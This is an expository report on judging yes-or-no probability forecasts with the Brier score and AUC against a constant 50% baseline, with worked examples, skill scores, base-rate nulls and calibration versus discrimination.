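# Judging yes-or-no probability forecasts against a constant 50%: AUC and the mean squared residual

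## The two measures and the constant 50% forecast

A probability forecast for a yes-or-no event is a number from 0 to 1. Nobody can mark a single forecast of 70% right or wrong, because 70% allows for both outcomes, but two common measures assess many forecasts together. The mean squared residual, better known as the Brier score, measures how far the probabilities were from what happened. The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, measures how well the forecasts rank events that happened above those that did not.

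AUC and the mean squared residual, also called the Brier score, are both widely used. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, counted nearly 8,000 papers that used ROC curves in 2017, against fewer than 50 a year up to 1990. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, describes the Brier score as widely used in clinical research and widely misread. People who report either measure often compare it with the score of a constant 50% forecast, which has a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUC of 0.5. Beating those figures can mean a great deal or very little, and telling which requires some care with the definitions.

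### Residuals and their squares

Write $y$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and $p$ for the forecast. The residual is $p - y$. Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, a study of whether the orders waiting on a stock exchange predict the next price move, subtract in this order too. A residual is then negative (or zero) when the event happened and positive (or zero) when it did not. Squaring removes the sign, and averaging over all $n$ cases gives the score:

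$$\text{mean squared residual} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here are six forecasts, sorted from the highest to the lowest.

| Forecast $p$ | Outcome $y$ | Residual $p - y$ | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | -0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 1 | -0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 1 | -0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.92, so the mean squared residual is 0.92/6, or about 0.153. Lower is better. The score is 0 only if every forecast is 0 or 1 and right, and 1 only if every forecast is 0 or 1 and wrong. Squaring gives large misses more weight. A residual of 0.6 is six times as large as a residual of 0.1, but it adds thirty-six times as much to the total. In the table, the two middle cases, where the forecaster leaned the wrong way, contribute 0.72 of the 0.92.

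### Brier's version and its scale

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score for weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the scoring schemes of the day could push a forecaster into "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, into announcing something other than what he thought would happen. Brier wanted a score that gave no reason to do so. He wrote it for any number of possible classes of weather. The forecaster gives each class a probability, and the score adds up the squared differences over all the classes before it averages over occasions:

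$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_{ij} - E_{ij})^2$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the probability given to class $j$ on occasion $i$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if that class occurred and 0 otherwise. Brier illustrated the measure with ten real forecasts of rain or no rain, which scored 0.19.

For a yes-or-no event, the sum over classes has two equal terms. A forecaster who gives rain the probability $p$ gives no rain the probability $1 - p$, so the residual for no rain is $(1-p) - (1-y) = -(p-y)$, which has the same square as the residual for rain. Brier's score is therefore exactly double the modern one and runs from 0 to 2. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* calculates both scores for a forecaster who gives snow a 75% chance on one day and 92% on the next, with snow falling on both days. The modern formula gives 0.034 and the original gives 0.069. The six forecasts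 above would score 0.307 on Brier's scale, and Brier's own ten rain forecasts would score 0.095 on the modern one.

This matters when comparing a published score with a constant 50% forecast. A score of 0.3 is comfortably better than the constant forecast on the original scale, where that forecast scores 0.5, but worse on the modern scale, where it scores 0.25. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses another convention for football matches with three possible results. It sums the squared residuals over the results, halves the sum "by convention" and puts a minus sign in front so that higher scores are better. A forecast that gave the eventual result 50% and the other two 25% each scores -0.1875. With two outcomes, the halving gives the modern score, apart from the sign. The rest of this report uses the modern scale, which runs from 0 to 1 with lower scores better.

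### The ROC curve, one threshold at a time

The second measure starts from turning the six probabilities into calls of "yes" or "no". The natural way to do this is to pick a threshold and call "yes" whenever the forecast reaches it. The hit rate is the share of "yes" calls among the events that happened, and the false alarm rate is the share of "yes" calls among the events that did not happen. Gneiting and Vogel note that the hit rate is also called the recall, the sensitivity, the true positive rate or the probability of detection, and that the false alarm rate is also called the fall-out, the false positive rate or one minus the specificity.

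The right threshold depends on the use. A doctor screening for a dangerous disease will accept more false alarms than someone filtering email should. The ROC curve removes the need to choose by using every threshold. It plots the two rates as the threshold falls past each forecast in turn, starting so high that no case gets a "yes". In the six-case example, three events happened and three did not, so each rate moves in steps of one third.

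| Lowest forecast that gets a "yes" | Outcome of the case just added | False alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with straight lines joining the points. It always runs from the bottom left corner of the unit square to the top right. The name comes from signal detection theory, where, according to a University of Bristol tutorial, the analysis began as a model of how well a receiver detects a signal in the presence of noise.

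*ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) describes a quicker way to draw the ROC curve. The cases are sorted from the highest forecast to the lowest, and the curve steps up for each event that happened and right for each event that did not. The steps for the six cases are up, up, right, up, right, right. With a perfect ranking, all the upward steps would come first and the curve would then run along the top of the square, with the whole square below it, so the area under the curve is a fair summary of how good the ranking is. Here the area splits into three columns, each one third wide. The first is 2/3 high and the other two reach the top, so the AUC is (2/3 + 1 + 1)/3, which is 8/9 or 0.889.

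### The area as a count of pairs

The area under the curve is the share of pairs, each made of one event that happened and one that did not, in which the event that happened had the higher forecast. Each step to the right along the curve belongs to one event that did not happen, and the curve's height at that step is the share of the events that happened whose forecasts were higher. If the square is divided into a grid with one column for each event that did not happen and one row for each event that did, each cell stands for one pair. The cell lies under the curve exactly when the forecaster put the pair in the right order. The six cases make 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, and eight are in the right order, so the area is 8/9. In the ninth pair, the event that happened had a forecast of 0.4 and the event that did not had a forecast of 0.6.

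Ties need one more rule. When two cases have the same forecast, the threshold passes both at once, so the curve moves up and to the right in a single sloping line. That line cuts the cell for the pair in half, and a tied pair therefore counts one half. With $n_1$ events that happened, $n_0$ that did not, $C$ pairs in the right order and $T$ pairs tied,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{C + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{n_1 n_0}$$

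If the forecaster had said 0.4 instead of 0.6 for the third case, the wrongly ordered pair would have become a tie and the AUC would have been 8.5/9, or 0.944. Gneiting and Vogel explain that the points on the straight line across a tie correspond to random mixtures of the two thresholds at its ends. Someone could reach any of these points on average by tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which threshold to apply.

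Hanley and McNeil (1982) brought the pair interpretation into medicine in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They credit the psychologists Green and Swets with proving it for experiments in which a person must tell which of two stimuli is noise and which is noise plus a signal. They credit Bamber with recognizing that the same quantity comes out of the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney test, a standard test of whether the values in one group tend to exceed those in another. In their example, a single reader rated the CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Of these patients, 58 were healthy and 51 were not, which gives 2,958 pairs with one patient from each group. The reader put 2,487 pairs in the right order, gave both patients the same rating in 310 and got 161 backwards. Counting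 each tie as half gives 2,642 out of 2,958, or 0.893, which matches the area under the reader's ROC curve. The AUC could be calculated even though the ratings were not probabilities, because it depends only on their order. The mean squared residual requires numbers that can be read as probabilities.

*Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) defines AUC for forecasts by the same count of pairs, and notes that it is undefined when every event happened or none did, because then there are no pairs to count. The mean squared residual can still be computed in those cases.

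### What a null forecaster is for

Scores of 0.153 and 0.889 are hard to interpret without a baseline. A null forecaster, which uses no information about the individual case, provides one. The simplest null forecaster always gives a probability of one half. Gould and Bonart use it for share prices, giving a rise a probability of 1/2 whatever the state of the waiting orders. On the six cases above, every residual is plus or minus one half, so the mean squared residual is 0.25. All nine pairs are ties, so the ROC curve is a straight line from corner to corner and the AUC is 0.5. The forecaster that scored 0.153 and 0.889 did better on both measures.

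The comparison is common enough that people have built new scales around it. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, take the square root of the Brier score, subtract it from 1 and express the result as a percentage, so that perfect foresight gets 100% and a constant 50% forecast gets 50%. They adopted this Brier Index as the main measure on ForecastBench, a benchmark of how well AI systems forecast. The six forecasts would come out at 60.8%. (That is not the share of calls the forecaster got right, as they are careful to warn.)

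Brier compared the forecasts with a forecaster without skill who said 30% every time, rather than 50%, because it had rained on 3 of his 10 occasions. This is the base-rate forecast, which assigns every case a probability equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. Brier showed that no other constant forecast can score better. On his doubled scale, it scored 0.42, while a constant 50% would have scored 0.50. The real forecasts scored 0.19, easily beating both, but a weaker set scoring between 0.42 and 0.50 would have looked skilled only against the constant 50%.

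Informative forecasts can also have an AUC of 0.5. Flach describes a forecaster that ranks half of the events of one kind at the top of the list and the other half at the bottom. The excellent ranking of the first half and the terrible ranking of the second cancel out. Someone who looked only at the AUC would take these forecasts for guesswork, although they contain a lot of information about the outcomes.

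A forecaster with no skill can beat both null scores if there are few enough cases. The University of Virginia Library illustrates the Brier score with ten predictions about whether a share will finish the week higher. The code on the page draws the predictions and the outcomes at random, independently of each other. The Brier score is 0.218, which is better than the constant forecast's 0.25, and the AUC for the same ten pairs works out at 0.74. In the long run, random predictions of this sort would average a Brier score of 1/3, much worse than the constant forecast.

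### Training data and test data

Luck of that kind is a bigger problem when a forecaster is scored on the same cases used to build it. Most statistical forecasters have settings, which people choose using past cases with known outcomes, called the training data. Settings chosen to fit those cases will also fit some chance patterns that won't recur, so a score on the training data tends to make the forecaster look better than it is. Scoring "out of sample" avoids this by holding some cases back as test data and scoring only on those. Gould and Bonart drew 25,200 price changes for each of ten shares, 100 from each of 252 trading days. For each share, they used a random 80% of the price changes (20,160) to fit a curve that turns the imbalance between waiting buy and sell orders into a probability that the price will rise next. They tested its forecasts on the other 5,040.

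The split between training and test data matters particularly when comparing a forecaster with a constant 50%. The constant forecast learns nothing from the data, so its mean squared residual is 0.25 and its AUC is 0.5 on both sets, and training data can make only the other forecaster look better than it is. The base-rate forecast has one number to learn. Brier noted that a working forecaster doesn't know in advance how often it will rain and would have to estimate the rate from climate records. In his example, using an estimate of 20% instead of the true 30% worsens the score from 0.42 to 0.44. Test data can also become less useful even if no one fits a model to them. An analyst who tries twenty forecasters on the same 5,040 cases and reports the best one has used those cases to choose it, and needs fresh cases to find out how good it is.

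## What a score of one quarter means

A constant 50% forecast scores 0.25 on any set of yes-or-no events, because its residual is always one half in size. Other forecasters' scores depend partly on luck. Someone who says 80% gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a lucky run can improve their average. *Who has the best probabilities?* describes the forecaster who always says 50% as one "for whom there is no such thing as luck". In a comparison with 0.25, all the sampling error is therefore in the other forecaster's score. No other constant forecast has this property. A forecaster who always says 30% gets 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so their average depends on the share of events that happened.

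### The safest forecast for a single case

One half is also the forecast with the smallest worst-case squared residual. A forecast $p$ has a squared residual of $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. Raising $p$ lowers the first and increases the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal, at $p = 1/2$, where both are one quarter. Any other forecast can score worse than one quarter. A forecast of 60%, for example, scores 0.36 if the event doesn't happen.

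Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, treat this as a game. A forecaster picks a probability, Nature picks the chance of the event, and the forecaster pays Nature the expected Brier score. Nature does best with a chance of one half, since that is the hardest chance to forecast even for someone who knows it. The forecaster's best reply is one half too, and neither side can gain by moving away. (They use Brier's doubled scale, on which the forecaster pays 1/2 rather than 1/4.)

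They also caution that this kind of worst-case reasoning has problems. One is that the weather isn't chosen to make the forecaster's score worse. Someone who guards against the worst case by always forecasting 50% scores exactly 0.25 everywhere, even in a desert where it rains twice a year.

### The expected score when the true chance is q

To say more, suppose that the event has a true chance $q$ of happening. Nobody observes $q$ for a single real event, but it is useful for working out what the score rewards. With probability $q$ the forecaster pays $(1-p)^2$, and with probability $1-q$ the forecaster pays $p^2$. The expected score is

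$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only $(p-q)^2$, the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance. The remainder, $q(1-q)$, is noise that no forecast can remove. The squared distance is zero only when $p = q$, so the best forecast is the true chance. By the same argument, a forecaster who doesn't know the true chance will expect the best score from stating their own belief about it. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, so it gives forecasters no reason for the hedging that Brier complained about.

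Many sensible-looking measures are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, its expected value would be $q + p(1-2q)$. When $q$ is above one half, this falls as $p$ rises, so a forecaster who believed 70% would do best to announce 100%. At $q = 1/2$, as Hoessly points out, every forecast has the same expected penalty, so the measure can't distinguish a careful forecaster from a reckless one.

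In this formula, an error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true chance, while the noise can add as much as 0.25. The difficulty of the events therefore often affects a score more than the quality of the forecasts does. Hoessly compares three sets of events that all have a base rate of 50%. Perfect forecasts, meaning forecasts equal to the true chances, have an expected score of 0.25 if every true chance is 50%, about 0.17 if the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and 0 if each event is either certain or impossible.

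A perfect forecaster would score 0.25 on fair coin tosses, so a score of 0.25 doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad. Someone who gives every event a probability of 0% or 100% and is wrong a quarter of the time would also score 0.25. You can't tell these two forecasters apart from the score alone.

### How accurate a forecast must be to beat one half

Both forecasters face the same noise, so a forecast $p$ beats one half in expectation when it is closer to the true chance:

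$$(p-q)^2 < \left(\tfrac12 - q\right)^2$$

The break-even point is halfway between the forecast $p$ and one half, at $\tfrac12\left(p+\tfrac12\right)$. To beat a constant 50% on average, a forecast above 50% needs the true chance to be above that point, and a forecast below 50% needs it to be below. For a forecast of 80%, the true chance must be above 65%.

| Forecast | Advantage over 50% if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | True chance needed to break even |
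|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.09 | -0.11 | 55% |
| 70% | 0.16 | -0.24 | 60% |
| 80% | 0.21 | -0.39 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.24 | -0.56 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.25 | -0.75 | 75% |

A forecaster can exaggerate how far an event's chance is from 50% by nearly a factor of two and still have a better expected score than a constant 50%. If the true chance is 66%, for example, a forecast of 80% is poor but slightly better than 50%. A forecast on the wrong side of 50% always has a worse expected score, even if it is close to 50%.

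If a forecast's lean is $d = p - \tfrac12$, its advantage over a 50% forecast is $|d| - d^2$ when it leans towards what happened and $-|d| - d^2$ when it leans the other way. The six forecasts in the earlier example leaned by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the two leans of 0.1 were wrong. The correct leans minus the wrong ones total 1.0, and the squares total 0.42. The average advantage is therefore $(1.0 - 0.42)/6 \approx 0.097$, which is the gap between 0.25 and the 0.153 they scored.

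*Who has the best probabilities?* applies the same algebra to departures from a historical frequency and compares the squared departures to a stake that the forecaster puts up in the hope of a larger payoff. A forecaster who leans the right way more often than not can still score worse than a constant 50% by leaning too far. For example, someone who says 100% or 0% every time and is right in 70% of cases scores 0.30, which is worse than 0.25. The same person would score 0.21 by saying 70% or 30% instead.

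Domingue, Rahal and colleagues (2025), in *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, simulated forecasts with an error of fixed size. They drew 1,000 true chances evenly between 20% and 80%, then made each forecast too high or too low by the same amount, choosing the direction at random. The forecasts beat a constant forecast of about 50% until the error reached about 17 percentage points, and did worse after that. The formula gives the same answer. True chances spread in this way have an average squared distance from 50% of 0.03, which is also the squared distance between a forecast and the true chance when the forecast is 17.3 points off.

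### A strange result near zero

The midpoint rule holds for any two forecasts, but some people find its results hard to accept near 0 and 1. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, compares forecasts of 0 and 25% for an event with a true chance of 10%. The true chance is below the midpoint of 12.5%, so the forecast of 0 has the better expected score, 0.1 against 0.1125. Jewson calls that forecast "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens one time in ten. He proposes scoring forecasts by the probability they gave to what happened, which produces the worst possible score if an event forecast as impossible happens even once.

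The effect is larger against a constant 50%. A forecaster who calls every event impossible beats the constant forecast whenever fewer than a quarter of the events happen. If one in five happens, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the constant 50%. This is because the Brier score measures distance in percentage points, and zero is closer to 20% than 50% is. Whether this is a fault in the score depends on what the forecasts are for. An insurer who treats a 20% risk as zero could go bankrupt, while someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella may do better with "never" than with "half the time". A forecaster can therefore beat 0.25 even if their most confident statements are not safe to rely on.

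### Three forecasters called "chance"

When people call a forecaster better or worse than "chance", they could mean at least three ways of forecasting without information. The first is to always forecast 50%. The second is to pick a random number between 0 and 1 for each case, with every value equally likely. The third is to toss a coin for each case and forecast either 0 or 1.

| Forecaster | Expected mean squared residual | Expected AUC |
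|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Picks a random probability | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin and says 0 or 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |

The coin tosser is wrong half the time and scores 1 for each mistake, so the expected score is 1/2. The random probability has an expected score of 1/3, the average of $u^2$ over all values of $u$ from 0 to 1, and by symmetry this is the same whether or not the event happens. In general, if a forecaster's guesses average 50% and are unrelated to the outcome, the expected score is one quarter plus the variance of the guesses. That variance is 1/12 for the random probability and 1/4 for the coin. None of these figures depends on the base rate.

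All three forecasters have an expected AUC of 0.5, because their forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes. An event that happened is as likely to have the higher forecast as an event that didn't, and ties count one half. The constant forecaster's AUC is always exactly 0.5, while the two random forecasters' AUCs vary around it.

A forecaster who scores 0.30 has done better than random probabilities but worse than a constant 50%, so whether that score shows skill depends on the baseline. People also use "chance" to mean different baselines. *Who has the best probabilities?* mentions that the forecaster who gives equal probabilities is sometimes called a "dart-throwing chimp", but objects that a chimp with darts is more like someone who picks one result at random and declares it certain. With three possible results, the chimp's average penalty is twice as large as that of equal probabilities.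 *Evaluation of algorithms using administrative health and structured electronic medical record data*, on detecting cancer recurrence from Canadian health records, uses "chance" to mean the base-rate forecast.

Averaging can also produce an improvement that looks like skill. If ten people each toss a coin and forecast 0 or 1, each has an expected score of 0.5. The average of their forecasts has an expected score of 0.275, because averaging cuts the variance to a tenth. This improvement comes from moving the forecast towards 50%, not from any knowledge of the outcome.

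### What the base rate alone can achieve

A forecaster can get below 0.25 without knowing anything about individual cases. Suppose a share $b$ of the events happen and the forecaster says $b$ every time. The residual is $b-1$ for the events that happen and $b$ for the rest, so the score is

$$b(1-b)^2 + (1-b)b^2 = b(1-b)$$

Always forecasting the base rate $b$ scores $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 at a base rate of 50%, 0.16 at 20% and 0.09 at either 10% or 90%. The forecaster doesn't need to know the base rate precisely to beat 0.25. A constant forecast $c$ scores $(c-b)^2 + b(1-b)$, so when 10% of the events happen, every constant below 50% scores better than a constant 50%. Always saying 40%, for example, scores 0.18.

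*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post by a staff member of the forecasting platform Metaculus, imagines King Odysseus hearing that the oracle of Delphi has a Brier score of 0.085. The king suspects that the questions were easy. If the events all had a true chance of 9.4%, a perfect forecaster would expect to score 0.085, and so would anyone who answered 9.4% to every question. Without the base rate, the king can't tell whether 0.085 reflects skill or a constant forecast.

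Knowing about individual cases can improve on the base-rate forecast's score of $b(1-b)$ only to the extent that their true chances differ. Perfect forecasts have an expected score of $b(1-b)$ minus the variance of the true chances, where $b$ is the average of those chances. In one of Hoessly's simulations, the true chances came from a model of smoking fitted to a US health survey in which 26.3% of people smoked. Always forecasting 26.3% would score about 0.194. Forecasting the true chances gave a median score of 0.168, a modest improvement.

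### Skill scores

A skill score expresses the comparison as the share of the null forecaster's score that a forecaster removes:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared residual}}{\text{null forecaster's mean squared residual}}$$

Against a constant 50%, the skill score is 1 minus 4 times the mean squared residual. Against a constant forecast of the base rate $b$, it is 1 minus the mean squared residual divided by $b(1-b)$. Both scores are 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for the constant forecast used as the comparison. Medical statisticians sometimes use the name "index of prediction accuracy" for a skill score against a model that uses no information about the individual patient, and *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation* describes models that score below zero as harmful.

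The choice of null can change the result a great deal.

| Forecasts | Base rate | Score | Skill against 50% | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six forecasts in the earlier example | 50% | 0.153 | 39% | 39% |
| Brier's ten rain forecasts | 30% | 0.095 | 62% | 55% |
| Perfect forecasts of who smokes | 26.3% | 0.168 | 33% | 13% |
| "Never", every time | 10% | 0.10 | 60% | -11% |

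Someone who always says "never" has almost as much skill as Brier's meteorologists when the null is 50%, but negative skill when the null is the base rate. Always forecasting the base rate $b$ gives a skill of $(1-2b)^2$ against 50%, which is 64% when 10% of events happen. When events are very rare, anyone who gives low probabilities has a skill close to 100% against 50%.

Weather forecasters usually measure skill against the base rate, which they call climatology. *GenCast* (2023), on an AI weather model, covers events as unusual as temperatures above the 99.9th percentile and uses as its null the share of places and times at which the event occurred. That share is calculated from the test data, so the null benefits slightly from hindsight, which can matter when there are few cases. If 100 events each have a true chance of 50%, the base rate computed afterwards has an expected score of 0.2475.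 This looks better than the 0.25 from a constant 50%, although no forecaster could have expected to beat 0.25 in advance.

Using the actual outcomes in the null also makes the skill score improper, as *Who has the best probabilities?* warns. A skill score against a fixed null is proper because it only rescales the Brier score. But dividing by $b(1-b)$ gives residuals more weight when the share of events, $b$, turns out to be close to 0 or 1. If events are uncommon, residuals therefore count most when few events happen, which gives a forecaster a reason to lower every forecast slightly. The effect is small with many cases, and using a base rate from earlier data avoids it.

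Skill scores for different sets of events aren't comparable either. Where it rains on half of all days, an error of 10 percentage points lowers the skill score by 4 points (0.01 divided by 0.25). Where it rains on one day in ten, the same error lowers it by 11 points (0.01 divided by 0.09). Hoessly advises against comparing scaled scores from different populations, since even perfect forecasts would get different scores.

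### When one half is the right null

A constant forecast of 50% is clearly the right baseline when "yes" and "no" are interchangeable, and the surest way to make them interchangeable is to randomise the labels. Suppose someone claims they can tell which of two wines is more expensive. The tester can toss a coin for each pair to decide which glass goes on the left, then ask for the probability that the wine on the left costs more. That chance is 50% by design, whatever the wines are, and any other constant forecast does worse in expectation. The taster therefore needs information about the wines to beat 0.25 over enough pairs.

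There is also an argument for forecasting one half when nobody knows the base rate. It is the old principle of indifference, which says that someone without evidence should give every possibility the same probability. Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, distinguishes three versions. The weakest applies only when there is no evidence, a stronger one applies when the evidence bears equally on all possibilities, and the strongest applies whenever equal probabilities are compatible with the evidence. Williamson defends the strongest version because equal probabilities minimise the worst expected loss. (Williamson uses logarithmic loss, but the Brier score gives the same answer for a yes-or-no event.) Williamson considers this a practical justification, because the principle goes well beyond what the evidence supports.

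The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has used the same worst-case reasoning with scores like Brier's to argue that people who know nothing should assign equal probabilities to every possibility. According to *Testing Minimax for Rational Ignorant Agents* (2017), Pettigrew gives no argument for guarding against the worst case and treats it as "normative bedrock". Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that such beliefs make it impossible to learn from experience. For example, if all 1,024 possible sequences of rain and no rain over ten days are equally likely, then after nine days of rain the chance of rain on the tenth is still 50%, because the two remaining sequences are equally likely.

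The constant 50% forecaster doesn't learn from outcomes. Someone who knows nothing about the events can reasonably answer 50% to the first question in a series, but has little reason to give the same answer to the hundredth, when the other ninety-nine outcomes are known. By then, even without other information, the forecaster could have moved towards the share of events that happened.

### Does the wording of the question decide the null?

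The standard objection to indifference is that the probabilities it gives depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. An indifferent forecaster gives Brazil a one-third chance of winning a football match when asked for the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, but one half when asked only whether Brazil will win. Williamson's version of the principle applies to the finest set of possibilities that a person can express, which would favour one third here, but the answer then still depends on how finely that person can divide the possibilities.

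Grünwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, replies to a similar complaint about choosing the most spread-out probabilities that they are the safest choice for a particular prediction game, and that different games can have different safest choices. In the yes-or-no game, a forecast of one half limits the loss to 0.25, while a forecast of one third risks a loss of 0.44. In the three-way game, equal thirds are safest. One half and one third don't contradict each other as long as nobody treats either as a fact about Brazil.

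This makes one half a safe answer to a yes-or-no question, but not a hard one to beat. *Who has the best probabilities?* puts the historical frequency of draws in international football at about 24%, which leaves about 38% for a win by either side. If a contest asks "Will this team win?" about one randomly chosen team in each match, someone who always says 38% expects to score 0.236, and someone who always says one third expects 0.238. Both beat the 0.25 from always saying one half, without knowing who is playing, because the question groups a draw with a loss. Rewording the question as "Will this team fail to win?" doesn't change these scores, since the Brier score treats yes and no alike. The forecast of 38% simply becomes 62%, and one half is the only constant forecast that stays the same.

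Sometimes a question's wording implies what the base rate should be. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022) scores forecasts of whether a weather measurement will stay at or below a level that about two thirds of past observations did not exceed, so the null is a constant 2/3. If the level were the median of past observations, the null would be a constant 1/2.

### The case for the base rate as the default

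Hoessly recommends comparing a model with a forecaster who always states the prevalence (the medical term for the base rate), using the same population. Domingue and colleagues also treat prevalence as the simplest baseline. Their measure converts each set of forecasts into a weighted coin that is equally hard to predict. It then calculates the expected winnings, per dollar staked, of someone who knows the better coin's weight and bets at odds based on the baseline coin. For passengers on the Titanic, knowing sex and class was worth about 35 cents per dollar compared with knowing only the overall survival rate.

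The base rate is the better default for most real data, because it stops a forecaster from getting credit for knowing that an event is uncommon. That credit is deserved, however, if the base rate was unknown in advance and the forecaster worked it out. A null that uses the base rate of the outcomes already contains that information, so the forecaster gets credit for it only when skill is measured against 50%. Metaculus calls the constant 50% forecaster a "natural, albeit not very helpful, baseline", which seems fair for questions that people write about the world. For labels shuffled by a coin flip, the two nulls differ only by sampling error, and 0.25 is the score to beat.

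## What each measure detects and misses

AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, while the mean squared residual depends on their values, so a forecaster can do better than a constant 50% on one measure and worse on the other.

### The same order with different probabilities

Any change to the forecasts that keeps their order also keeps the ROC curve and the AUC. The six forecasts in the opening example (0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1) had an AUC of 0.889 and a mean squared residual of 0.153. Suppose the forecaster shrinks each forecast's distance from 0.5 to a tenth of what it was, so that 0.9 becomes 0.54 and 0.4 becomes 0.49. The AUC is still 0.889, but the mean squared residual rises to 0.234, only slightly better than the 0.25 for a constant 50%. If the forecasts are instead 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94, in the same order, the AUC is again 0.889, but the mean squared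 residual is 0.455. This is far worse than a constant 50% because the forecaster was almost certain that all six events would happen, and three of them didn't.

*Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) gives a similar example for loans, using a toy dataset. The original forecasts have an AUC of 0.91 and a Brier score of 0.17. Halving every forecast doesn't change the AUC but raises the Brier score to 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 from a constant 50%, even though the ranking is still very good.

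AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, and how much this matters depends on how they are used. A clinic that can see 100 patients this week needs to know which 100 are most at risk, and halving every forecast doesn't change the list. A patient deciding whether a 5% risk justifies an operation needs that number to be accurate.

### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts are calibrated if their probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the mean squared residual into parts that correspond to these two qualities.

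Put all cases with the same forecast into one group. Group $k$ has the forecast $p_k$ and contains a share $w_k$ of all cases, and a share $f_k$ of its events happened. Its average squared residual is $(p_k - f_k)^2 + f_k(1-f_k)$, by the same algebra that gave the expected score for a true chance $q$. Averaging over the groups, with $b$ for the base rate, gives

$$\text{mean squared residual} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(f_k - b)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

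Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast and is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events. A forecaster therefore beats the base-rate forecast exactly when their discrimination is greater than their miscalibration. The constant 50% forecast has no discrimination, and its miscalibration is $(\tfrac12 - b)^2$, which always adds up to one quarter with the uncertainty. To beat it, a forecaster needs

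$$\text{discrimination} + \left(\tfrac12 - b\right)^2 > \text{miscalibration}$$

At a base rate of 50% the middle term is zero and the two nulls are the same.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use an example to show why calibration isn't enough. It rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the days given 50%, but the first has a mean squared residual of 0 and the second has 1/4. A third forecaster, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, separates the wet days from the dry ones perfectly, so the AUC is 1. The mean squared residual is 1/16, all of it due to miscalibration.

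A forecaster can also be calibrated without any expertise. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 result by Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a procedure using no knowledge of meteorology can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. They therefore recommend testing experts by the Brier score.

Miscalibration can be fixed. If it rained on only 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, changing those forecasts to 40% removes the miscalibration and leaves the discrimination unchanged. That correction needs hindsight, but Foster and Hart prove that a similar one works in real time. It replaces each day's forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this improves the Brier score by at least the amount of the original miscalibration. It can't add discrimination, because that would take new information about which days will be wet.

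### Measuring the two parts on real forecasts

When every forecast is different, as in the six-case example, Murphy's formula gives any forecaster the greatest possible discrimination, because each group contains only one case and $f_k$ is always 0 or 1. Analysts usually avoid this by grouping similar forecasts, such as all those from 60% to 70%, but the results then depend on the boundaries they choose.

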